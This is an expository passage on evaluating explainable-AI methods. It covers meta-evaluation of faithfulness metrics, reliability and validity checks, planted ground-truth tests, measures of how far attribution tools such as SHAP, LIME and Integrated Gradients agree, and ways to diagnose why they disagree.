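Without ground truth, nobody can say what score an explanation should get, but it is still possible to say how the score should respond to certain changes. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a procedure called MetaQuantus on this idea. They alter only the input or the model's parameters, because they can see how those changes affect the prediction. A change counts as minor if the predicted class stays the same and as disruptive if it changes.

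The procedure has four steps:

1. Use the metric to score explanations from several tools on a set of test inputs.
2. Add minor noise, produce the explanations again and rescore them. Repeat this several times (five in the published experiments).
3. Do the same with disruptive noise. In the test that alters the model, for example, the evaluator multiplies every parameter by a random number, which stays very close to 1 for minor noise and varies widely for disruptive noise.
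4. Calculate four components, each between 0 and 1, and average them.

Under minor noise, two of the components measure whether the scores keep the same distribution and how often each tool keeps its place in the ranking. Under disruption, the other two measure whether the distribution changes and how often an explanation scores worse than before. These are the results for three metrics on ImageNet when the noise was in the model.

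| Metric | Same scores after minor noise | Same ranks after minor noise | Different scores after disruption | Worse scores after disruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Pointing Game | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The last two metrics have almost the same average, which hides opposite faults. Faithfulness correlation was unstable. Under minor noise, each of the three tools kept its rank about a third of the time, roughly as often as if the ranking had been shuffled at random. Some of this instability may have come from the metric itself, which picks sets of features at random. Pointing Game was very stable under minor noise, but its results also hardly changed when noise wrecked the model. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the region marked as the object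 is often so large in ImageNet that even scattered attributions fall inside it. The results changed more on a dataset with smaller regions.

None of the ten metrics tested reached an average of 1, but this is weaker evidence against them than it may seem. The "same scores" component is an average of p-values from a test of whether the scores have shifted. When noise moves scores up about as often as down, p-values average about 0.5, so even a metric that is robust to noise may get only 0.5 on this component. It is also unclear whether every metric should give worse scores when the model is disrupted. A complexity metric, for instance, need not do so if the disrupted model's explanation happens to be short.

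Hedström and colleagues warn that the procedure tests reliability, not validity. Suppose a metric ignored the explanation and returned the model's confidence in the class it first predicted. Minor noise would barely change this number and disruption would lower it, so the metric would do well without measuring anything about explanations. Pixel-Flipping is a real example of this gap, because it was the better of the two faithfulness metrics here but was also among those that ranked random maps well in Stassin and colleagues' experiment. Hedström and colleagues also tested only image classifiers, although four of the metrics behaved similarly across three quite different network designs.

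### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have more specific names for what can go wrong with a test, and four of them carry over to metrics.

*Test-retest reliability* is the correlation between two rounds of scores for the same explanations. *Internal consistency* is how well the parts of a test agree, which for a metric usually means its scores on different subsets of the data. Campbell and Fiske's two requirements are *convergent validity*, which means that a metric agrees with others that measure the same quality, and *divergent validity*, which means that it does not agree closely with metrics that measure different qualities.

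The usual formula for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. If a metric scores each explanation on J subsets of the data, then

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − sum of the subsets' variances / variance of the total score)

If two subsets each have a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 4 when they agree perfectly and 2 when they are unrelated. Alpha is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this approach to image explanations. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, to 86% accuracy, and explained its outputs for 10,000 test images with four tools and an edge detector. They then scored the heatmaps with three metrics. Two of the metrics deleted pixels in order of attribution, one starting with the most relevant pixels and the other with the least relevant. The third changed one pixel at a time and correlated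 the resulting changes in the network's output with the attributions. Each metric replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

They treated each image as a rater and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each metric ranked the tools across images. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, partly because the edge detector was easy to rank. Without the edge detector, alpha for the same metric fell to 0.37 with average colours and 0.13 with random ones.

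When the ranking of tools changes from image to image, a tool's average score is a poor guide to which tool will explain the next image best. The metrics may not be at fault, because the tools' relative quality may really change between images. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the model, tool and metric are too closely coupled to separate the causes.

The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. The correlation between the one-pixel metric and deletion starting with the most relevant pixels ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the tool. Between deletion starting with the most relevant pixels and deletion starting with the least relevant, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues called this low internal consistency, although in Campbell and Fiske's terms it is closer to a failure of convergent validity. The ranking of the tools also reversed between the two orders. When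 deletion began with the least relevant pixels, the edge detector was among the best. Its map gives low relevance to large areas of flat colour, and painting those areas with an average colour removes little that the classifier needs. An evaluator who relied on this metric alone could have chosen the edge detector, even though its maps don't depend on the model.

These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general judgment of metrics. Their checks have remained more useful than the specific figures. For example, *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of these checks to newer metrics.

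*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to language models and added tests of validity. A concept-based explanation describes a pattern in a model's internal activations as representing an idea, such as compass directions. Li and colleagues took 100 concepts from single neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and another 100 from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once).

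Researchers tested seven measures of faithfulness and seven of readability. The faithfulness measures strengthen or remove a concept in the model and record how its output changes. Most of the readability measures take the words most closely tied to the concept and check how similar in meaning they are. Input readability is based on words that activate the concept, and output readability on words that the concept makes the model more likely to produce. Each measure had to reach 0.9 on both test-retest reliability and consistency between data subsets, and four of the 14 failed.

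| Rejected measure | What it does | Check failed | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Score | A language model describes the concept, then predicts its activations from the description | Test-retest | Randomness in the language model's output |
| GRAD-Loss | Records how a tiny increase in the concept changes the model's training loss | Subset consistency | Link between gradient and loss during training |
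| IN-UCI and IN-UMass | Count how often the concept's words occur together | Subset consistency | Wide variety in the words tied to different concepts |

Li and colleagues then built the kind of table that Campbell and Fiske recommended. Every remaining measure has a row and a column, grouped by the quality it is supposed to measure. The diagonal shows each measure's consistency and the other cells show the correlation between two measures. In outline, it came out like this:

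| | Faithfulness | Input readability | Output readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | About 0.5 | 0.0 to 0.3 | 0.0 to 0.3 |
| Input readability | | Moderate | Below 0.15 |
| Output readability | | | Moderate |

This roughly fits the pattern that Campbell and Fiske looked for. However, faithfulness measures agreed more when they altered the concept in the same way or recorded the same change in output, so some of the 0.5 reflects shared procedure rather than faithfulness. Input and output readability hardly correlate, which suggests that "readability" is two qualities. Averaging them into one score would hide the difference.

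The fixed threshold can also reject a useful metric. Li and colleagues asked people to rate the concepts, and LLM-Score's correlation with the ratings of input readability was 0.54, almost equal to the best metric's 0.56. (Whether such ratings are valid is a separate problem.) Averaging repeated measurements reduces this kind of random variation, so the better objection to LLM-Score may be its price, about a dollar per concept for a single run.

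### Planting the right answer

Agreement between metrics can't rule out a shared error, so the most direct check is to use a model whose correct explanation the evaluator already knows. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) created such models by altering the training data. They randomly labeled photographs of two similar bird species, so nothing in the original pictures could predict the labels. Then they altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A model that ignored the watermark would be right about half the time, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using it.

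They trained 100 models with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, a correct heatmap would put nearly all its attribution in the region where the alteration could appear. That region has to include places where a watermark could have appeared but didn't, because a model can also use its absence. SHAP did best of the five tools, with 69% of its attribution in these regions. A random map would have put 40% there, because the regions covered 40% of the picture on average.

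Zhou and colleagues did the same with beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. People often explain a network's output using its attention weights, which control how much each word contributes inside the network. In this model the articles received 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words.

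The method these experiments use to test tools can also test a metric, by checking whether the metric scores a correct explanation higher than an incorrect one. An early example, *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024), applied four faithfulness metrics to decision trees, which are simple enough that their exact explanations are available.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, apply the test to explanations that language models write in words. They change the facts a model relies on, mostly by putting false ones in its instructions. For example, they give one copy of the model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false fact that London is. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is therefore faithful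 to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric's score is the share of cases in which it rates the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, and guessing would give 0.50.

Of seven metrics tested on four tasks with two fairly small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, none was significantly better than chance in every combination of task and model. The most dependable, Paraphrasing, rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether its answer stays the same. It scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations, but significantly so in only five. On fact-checking, Filler Tokens, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.82 for one model and 0.28 for the other. A score that far below 0.50 means the metric usually favoured the wrong explanation.

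Some of the worst scores are partly due to the scoring method. One metric scored 0.00 in every case, but it gives only a pass or a fail, so two explanations often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced pass-or-fail verdicts with graded scores, a metric called Early Answering rose from 0.03 to 0.75 on one task. The edits to the models may also have failed on the analogy task, where the edited models gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability less than half the time. Failed edits can't explain the low scores on fact-checking, where nearly all the edits seem to have worked and several metrics still scored below 0.50.

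Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend planted tests to new kinds of data. They first use computer-drawn birds made of six parts, such as beak and wings. A part's true importance is how much the trained model's output drops when that part is removed. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the model has already been trained on pictures like the altered ones. They apply the same idea to time series, made by tracing each bird's outline, and to tables, where they lower one feature by a small step. They tested nine tools and report significant limitations.

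### Whether planted results carry over

Chaszczewicz's objection, that success on planted models may not carry over to real data, has some support. Tomsett and colleagues could make ground-truth heatmaps only with very simple models, and the results did not resemble those for more complex ones. Hedström and colleagues add that a designer may be wrong about what a model uses, even in a toy dataset. Zhou and colleagues found a case of this in earlier research that paired dogs and birds with distinctive backgrounds and took the background to be the correct explanation. A model trained on those pictures could also do well using only the animals.

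Random labels address Hedström and colleagues' point because they leave the model nothing else to use. Measuring importance on the trained model, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do, also addresses it, but assumes a particular definition of importance. If either the right beak or the right wings are enough for the model, the "true" importance of each part is zero, while Shapley values give each a half, the same problem as with the either-or loan penalty. The test would then count SHAP's values as wrong only because SHAP defines importance differently.

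Zhou and colleagues answer the wider objection by comparing their tests to the unit tests that programmers run on small pieces of software. Failing an easy case is a good reason not to trust a tool or metric on a hard one, though passing does not show that it will work on the real model. They recommend a "dry run" on a planted model before analysing the real one. Their reply seems fair as long as the planted model resembles the real one. A failure on a toy network is much weaker evidence about how the tool or metric will perform on a large one.

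A lender could test a faithfulness metric on its own data by copying the loan records, shuffling the outcomes, adding a column that matches the new outcomes and retraining the same type of model. A correct refusal notice for that model would name only the new column, and any metric that gave a better score to a notice about income and loan length would be unfit for use. This test would not show whether the metric works for factors that matter only in combination, such as a short credit history with high credit use. To test that, the lender would have to make the outcome depend on two new columns together and decide beforehand how much importance a correct explanation should give each one.

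## Measuring how far explanation tools agree

Besides scoring explanations with metrics, evaluators can compare tools with one another, which is already common. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree.

Twenty-one of the interviewees considered the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, so they counted a different set as disagreement. Nineteen counted a difference in sign, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features, such as salary and credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, which Schwarzschild and colleagues later used.

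### Why the measures use ranks and signs

None of the six measures compares the attribution values themselves. All but one of the interviewees said that values from different tools are not directly comparable. Tools can report values in different units. In the experiments of *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), SHAP values were in units of probability, while LIME's coefficients gave the change per standard deviation of each feature. A gap between 0.20 and 0.02 could therefore come from the units alone. Multiplying every attribution in a list by ten changes the values but not their order or signs.

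To compare the sizes of attributions from different tools, evaluators can divide each attribution by the sum of the absolute values in its list. For the toy lender in the first section, SHAP's +0.20 for loan length and −0.03 for bankruptcies become 87% and −13%, while LIME's +0.02 and +0.30 become 6% and 94%. This puts the two lists on one scale, but they still describe different things.

Ranks can still depend on the units of the features. The toy lender's gradient ranks bankruptcies first when loan length is measured in months. When it is measured in decades, the gradient for length becomes 2.4 and the order reverses, though the model and the applicant are the same. SHAP's order would not change. An evaluator should put the features on a common scale, such as standard deviations, before ranking gradients or LIME coefficients.

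### The six measures

Four of the measures use only the top k features of each explanation, meaning the k features with the largest attributions in absolute value. The interviewees typically looked at the top five to ten. Suppose that k is 4 and two tools explain the same loan refusal as follows.

| Rank | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt + | Debt + |
| 2 | Income − | Age + |
| 3 | Age + | Income + |
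| 4 | History − | Savings − |

Each measure counts the features that meet its condition and divides by k.

| Measure | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In both lists | 3/4 (debt, income, age) |
| Sign agreement | In both lists with the same sign | 2/4 (debt, age) |
| Rank agreement | In both lists at the same rank | 1/4 (debt) |
| Signed rank agreement | In both lists with the same sign and rank | 1/4 (debt) |

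The other two measures compare how the tools order any set of features that the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both tools put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of features in the set. For debt, income and age, the tools agree on the order of two of the three pairs, so pairwise agreement is 0.67, and the rank correlation is 0.5. Adding history and savings raises both figures to 0.8 because both tools rank these two features below the other three, even though the tools disagree about which of the two matters more. Anyone who reports these measures has to say which features they included.

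Rank agreement can be very strict. If tool B had listed savings, debt, income and age, it would share three features with tool A in the same order, but each would be one place lower and rank agreement would be zero. In the 2024 journal version of their study, Krishna and colleagues added a less strict measure that scores each shared feature as 1 − (rank difference / k). The sum of these scores, divided by k, is 0.56 here.

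*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. For tools A and B that is 3/5, so "75% overlap" and "60% overlap" can describe the same two explanations.

Counterfactual explanations have no attributions to rank, so they need a different measure. In *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie compares the direction and size of the changes each tool recommends. One tool might recommend that an applicant raise their salary by $10,000, while another recommends no change to salary.

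### How much agreement chance would produce

Two tools that picked features at random would still be expected to share some. Suppose tool B chooses its top k at random from d features. Each of tool A's top k features has a k/d chance of being on B's list. The expected number of shared features is k × k/d, and dividing by k gives an expected feature agreement of k/d. The same reasoning gives chance levels for the other measures, if each sign is equally likely to be plus or minus.

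| Measure | Tools A and B | Chance level, 7 features | Chance level, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.75 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Rank agreement | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

For random orders, pairwise rank agreement averages 0.5 and rank correlation averages 0, however many features there are.

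A feature agreement of 3/4 therefore means little when the model has seven features. Random lists would share at least three of their four features about 37% of the time. With 20 features they would do so only 1.3% of the time. One way to correct for this is to rescale the score so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

corrected agreement = (observed − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

This gives 0.42 for seven features and 0.69 for twenty. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* proposed a chance-corrected index for a related problem, in which a program that selects a model's features returns different ones when the training data change.

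The correction matters especially for text, because sentences vary in length. With k fixed at 4, chance agreement is 0.67 for a six-word sentence and 0.10 for a forty-word one. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) notes that a fixed cutoff, such as counting every word with an attribution above 0.1, also fails, because attributions tend to shrink as sentences get longer. The paper instead sets k separately for each explanation, based on how its attributions are distributed. This reduced the disagreement, particularly for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the feature's value). An evaluator who varies k this way still needs to calculate chance agreement for each sentence, since a larger k raises agreement by itself.

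Any two tools that detect a model's heavy reliance on debt will agree more than chance would predict, so beating chance shows little. A useful upper reference is the agreement between repeated runs of the same tool. SHAP usually estimates its values from random samples, so a second run can give a different answer. Hwang and colleagues ran it twice on one loan refusal with the same model. The top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, the checking account and credit history in the second. Two random lists of three from that dataset's 16 features would also have no features in common about half the time. This is a single, striking example, but it shows that a low agreement score between SHAP and LIME might be due entirely to SHAP's variation between runs.

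*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reruns each tool with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices) and compares every pair of runs. It calls a change in attribution large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences between these runs.

### Six tools on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues used their measures to compare LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), Integrated Gradients, simple gradients, gradient × input and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many points around the input. Two datasets were tables: COMPAS, with seven features describing 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features describing 1,000 loan applicants. The others contained news sentences and photographs. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so random variation between runs should account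 for little of the disagreement.

| Data | Comparison | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | Rank correlation, all 15 pairs of tools | Negative for several defendants in 10 pairs | 0 |
| News, top 11 words | Rank agreement, all pairs | Mostly below 0.1 | About 0.02 |
| News, top 11 words | Feature agreement, gradient and gradient × input | 0.61 | About 0.25 |
| News, all words | Rank correlation, LIME with other tools | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 |
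| News, all words | Rank correlation, KernelSHAP with other tools | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 |
| Photographs, by region | Rank correlation, LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.90 | 0 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Rank correlation, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 | 0 |

The chance levels, which are not part of the original study, change how some of its findings can be interpreted. On COMPAS, feature agreement was slightly higher than most of the other measures, but random explanations would also have scored higher on it than on the stricter measures. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three. Feature agreement therefore could not fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

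Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest this may be because German Credit has more features. Some of the drop is due to chance agreement, which is 1/d for d features and falls from 0.14 on COMPAS to 0.05 on German Credit. They also compared four datasets with 7 to 128 features, using rank correlation and pairwise agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other tools on the largest dataset.

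Other patterns remain after the correction. On COMPAS, rank agreement fell as k rose, although its chance level is the same for every k, so the tools agreed more about the first few places than about the later ones. Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs did not agree well with each other. This split matches what the tools compute, since only the second pair multiplies gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

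The contrast between regions and pixels is harder to interpret because the two comparisons used different tools. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement could depend on how finely an evaluator divides the picture. Using pictures of newborn babies in pain, Pirie compared Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with maps of where people looked. The tools matched these maps better when he compared regions, such as the nose and mouth, than when he compared pixels. This supports the suggestion only indirectly, because it measures agreement with people rather than between tools.

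### What people do when the tools conflict

For a second study, Krishna and colleagues recruited 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions, judged how far the explanations in each pair agreed, and said which one they would rely on. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed, even though the researchers had picked, for each pair of tools, the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation.

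Participants answered "it depends" in 38% of the conflicts. When they chose a method, they favoured KernelSHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

| Tool | Reasons for choosing it |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Better for tables (36%), more familiar (25%), a better method overall (14%) |
| LIME | Better for tables (54%), more familiar or easier to interpret (15%) |
| SmoothGrad | The explanation shown looked better, for example by matching intuition (58%), newer or better paper (33%) |
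| Integrated Gradients | Better paper (86%) |

Hardly any of these reasons concern whether the explanation was faithful to the model the participants were looking at. A tool's reputation is the same for every prediction, and a match with intuition shows only that an explanation is plausible. Some participants who answered "it depends" gave better reasons. One said the choice should depend on whether they wanted to compare the person with a baseline or understand how the model behaves on similar inputs.

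The best-known figure from Krishna and colleagues' study, 86%, comes from a final question about how participants resolve conflicts in their own work. It combines the half who described arbitrary choices, such as "picking their favorite algorithm", with the 36% who did not know or had no method. The remaining 14% would use a metric, such as one for faithfulness.

These percentages are based on answers from only 14 people, so 86% means 12 people. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. Twelve people took part in both studies, so the two are not independent. The studies are good evidence that experienced users run into conflicts and often have no principled way to resolve them, but they can't be used to estimate how common this is across the profession.

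Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Insights*, sorted 663 questions about explanation tools on Stack Overflow, a programmers' help site, and surveyed 52 practitioners. Only 14 of the questions (2.1%) were about disagreement between explanations. But 19 of the practitioners (37%) named disagreement as the problem that most affected their use of the tools, more than named any other, and 22 (42%) rated it extremely severe.

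Roy and colleagues suggest that users first have to get the tools working and only later notice the conflicts. Another likely reason is that people go to Stack Overflow when their code fails, and two conflicting explanations produce no error message. The survey's respondents were also more divided than the headline figures suggest, since 14 of the 52 rated disagreement as mild or not severe. More than a third were academics, and nearly a quarter were only slightly familiar with explanation tools.

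*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 34 users, about 70% of them academics, about a recent project. The answers show how people choose a tool, though the survey did not ask about conflicts between tools. Ease of use or good documentation was a reason for 53%, popularity for 47% and rigorous research for only 29%. Nearly a quarter did not know which tool to choose, and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. About a third used a quantitative metric, while 15% did not check their explanations at all and assumed they were correct because they matched expectations.

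Neither survey measures how often tools conflict in everyday work. In October 2026, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues described such conflicts as common, but the evidence they cited was still the original 25 interviews.

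## Finding out why two tools disagree

Suppose a lender's risk score depends on the number of credit cards an applicant holds (c) and the length of their credit history in decades (h):

s = 3c − 4ch

Suppose the risk score is 3c − 4ch, where c is the number of cards and h is the length of history in decades. Cards raise the risk for someone with no history and lower it for someone with a long one. An applicant with two cands and ten years of history scores 6 − 8 = −2. The gradient for cards is 3 − 4h, which is −1 for this applicant. The Shapley value is measured from a baseline of no cards and no history, where the score is 0. Adding the cards before the history raises the score by 6, and adding them after the history lowers it by 2, so the Shapley value for cards is the average, +2.

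The two tools give the cards opposite signs, and both are correct. A third card would lower the score from −2 to −3, and the two existing cards add 2 when averaged over both orders. The signs differ because the features interact through the term 4ch. Without it, both numbers would be positive.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these tools, propose a protocol for investigating such conflicts:

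1. Check that both tools explain the same output of the model, at the same level of detail.
2. Compare their baselines and their ways of removing features.
3. Measure each tool's approximation error against a run with a larger budget, such as more samples.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if the earlier checks don't account for it.

For the credit cards, the search ends at step 2, because the Shapley value compares the applicant with someone who has no cards and no history, while the gradient uses no baseline.

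### Same output, same features

Two tools can disagree because they explain different outputs of the same classifier. If one explains the probability of default and the other the probability of repayment, every attribution changes sign, because the two probabilities add up to 1. A mismatch between probability and log-odds is harder to spot, but the totals can reveal it, because SHAP values and Integrated Gradients both add up to the change in the explained output from the baseline. If the model moves from a 12% chance of default at the baseline to 94% for the applicant, attributions of the probability should add up to 0.82, and attributions of the log-odds to about 4.7.

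Two tools can disagree because one splits a feature that the other keeps whole, which can push that feature down the ranking. If one tool treats the purpose of a loan as a single feature worth 0.30 and another spreads the same 0.30 evenly over three yes-or-no columns, income at 0.15 ranks below purpose in the first tool but above each of the three columns in the second. Adding up the scores of the three columns usually gives a fair comparison. With Shapley values, though, the total can differ from the value purpose gets when it is treated as one feature from the start, so it is safer to rerun the tool with purpose as a single feature.

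### Baselines and ways of removing features

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained networks on simulated data, so they knew each feature's true effect. In one example the outcome was x₁ + x₂ + x₃² + x₄ plus noise, and x₂ averaged 2. When x₂ is 2, Integrated Gradients should give it about 2 if the baseline is zero and about 0 if the baseline is the average. The gradient is about 1 whatever the value of x₂. A user could therefore find x₂ important or irrelevant depending on the baseline, which they may never have checked.

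In larger simulations, Koenen and Wright correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. Most tools did well and agreed with each other when the continuous features were rescaled to an average of zero, which makes the zero baseline and the average baseline the same. Simple gradients did badly because the gradient of a linear effect is the same for every case, so it doesn't reflect how much the feature contributed to each one. Gradients were almost perfect for linear effects on a different task, which was to separate ten features that mattered from ten that did not.

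Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. They tested no interactions or correlated features, so their evidence supports this only for models that add up separate effects. The correlation between two tools' scores also ignores constant shifts, so the scores can correlate perfectly across cases while the tools still rank the features differently for one applicant.

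Tools that remove features also need a rule for filling the gaps. Sarpong and Commey describe three common rules. A single-reference rule fills every gap with values from one fixed example. An interventional rule uses values from other applicants, regardless of what is known about the applicant in question. A conditional rule uses values that are likely given the features that remain.

The last two rules give different answers when features are correlated. Suppose a model's score is the applicant's income, and the data also contain monthly spending, which rises and falls exactly with income. The applicant is one unit above average on both. The interventional rule gives income 1 and spending 0, because the model never uses spending. The conditional rule gives each feature 0.5, because either one is enough to work out the score.

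A lender who wants to know what the model uses needs the interventional answer. Someone looking for stand-ins for a protected characteristic might want the conditional answer, which shows what each feature reveals about the score. The interventional rule creates unrealistic applicants, such as one with a high income and very low spending, and the model may behave erratically on them. The conditional rule needs an estimate of how all the features vary together, which is hard to get. Sarpong and Commey suggest the interventional rule as the default for tree models on tabular data, and they regard a Shapley value as underdetermined if it is reported without its rule.

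### Which nearby inputs the tool describes

Even tools with no explicit baseline describe the model over some range of inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common tools all fit a linear model to the original model over a neighbourhood (a set of altered inputs). The tools differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit.

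| Tool | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Vanishingly small changes |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a version of LIME for continuous features) | Random noise added to the features |
| Gradient × input | Points very close to the input, on the line from zero |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole line from zero to the input |
| LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion | Copies with some features set to zero |

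Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve over all inputs. If the original model is linear, that smallest error is zero, so the theorem guarantees no error. The choice of neighbourhood matters more when the model is more curved.

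An example from Sarpong and Commey shows the effect in numbers. The score is 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then levels off, and the input is x = 1. The gradient there is 0.034. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives 0.993. Treating each number as a slope gives these predictions:

| Change in x | Actual fall in score | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from Integrated Gradients |
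|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.099 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.993 |

The gradient is nearly accurate for the small change but very inaccurate for the large one. Integrated Gradients is exact for the large change but overstates the small one more than twentyfold.

If an evaluator uses a faithfulness metric to settle the conflict, the tools that score best depend on how the evaluator changes the features, as they did with infidelity. Han and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy for 100 cases, then changed the features that each tool ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input scored best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and simple gradients scored best.

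Han and colleagues recommend choosing tools that recover the original model when it is linear. For continuous features, this favours gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which return the model's weights. The other tools return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The test makes sense for someone who wants to know how the score responds to changes in the features, but someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed would prefer the multiplied version.

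### Approximation error

Many tools only estimate the quantity they are supposed to compute. Integrated Gradients, for example, replaces an average along a line with an average over a limited number of points. For the levelling-off score above, the exact answer is 0.993. Ten evenly spaced points, each at the end of its step, give 0.77, and 100 points give 0.97. This error can be detected because the attributions add up to less than the change in the score.

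Checking that the attributions add up to the right total is less useful with KernelSHAP. Common implementations force the total to be correct however few samples they use, so the individual values can still be far off. Repeated runs with different random seeds show these errors better. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many.

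To check whether sampling error explains a disagreement, an evaluator can compare the gap between the tools with how much each tool's result changes when it gets more samples. If LIME and SHAP differ by 0.10 on income, and each changes by only 0.01 with ten times as many samples, sampling error is an unlikely cause. If SHAP changes by 0.08, the disagreement may disappear with more samples. Adding samples reduces only random error and error from coarse averaging, so it won't fix a mistake in the baseline or in the choice of output.

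### What a substantive disagreement means

Two exact calculations can pass all these checks and still differ. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differed for the function min(x₁, x₂) in the first section because they divide a joint effect by different rules, so extra computation will not reconcile them. An evaluator can usefully report the joint effect itself, measured by changing the features separately and then together.

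Sometimes two tools must agree in theory. For example, KernelSHAP run on every combination of features gives the same values as an exact Shapley calculation with the same removal rule. If the two still differ after the evaluator has matched every setting, the likely cause is a software error.

Sarpong and Commey state as a principle that when tools make different choices, their disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. This seems slightly too strong. In a linear model, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline are identical if they use the same baseline. A gap between them therefore shows that the model is not linear between the baseline and the input. For the applicant with two cards, multiplying each gradient by its feature's value gives −2 for cards and −8 for history, a total of −10, but the score is only 2 below the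 baseline's. This mismatch takes little computation to find and is a warning that the features interact.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Matching the tools' settings doesn't guarantee that either tool answers the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied people who use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed, for example whether a higher income would lower the risk score. Their main theorem covers every tool with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

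- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

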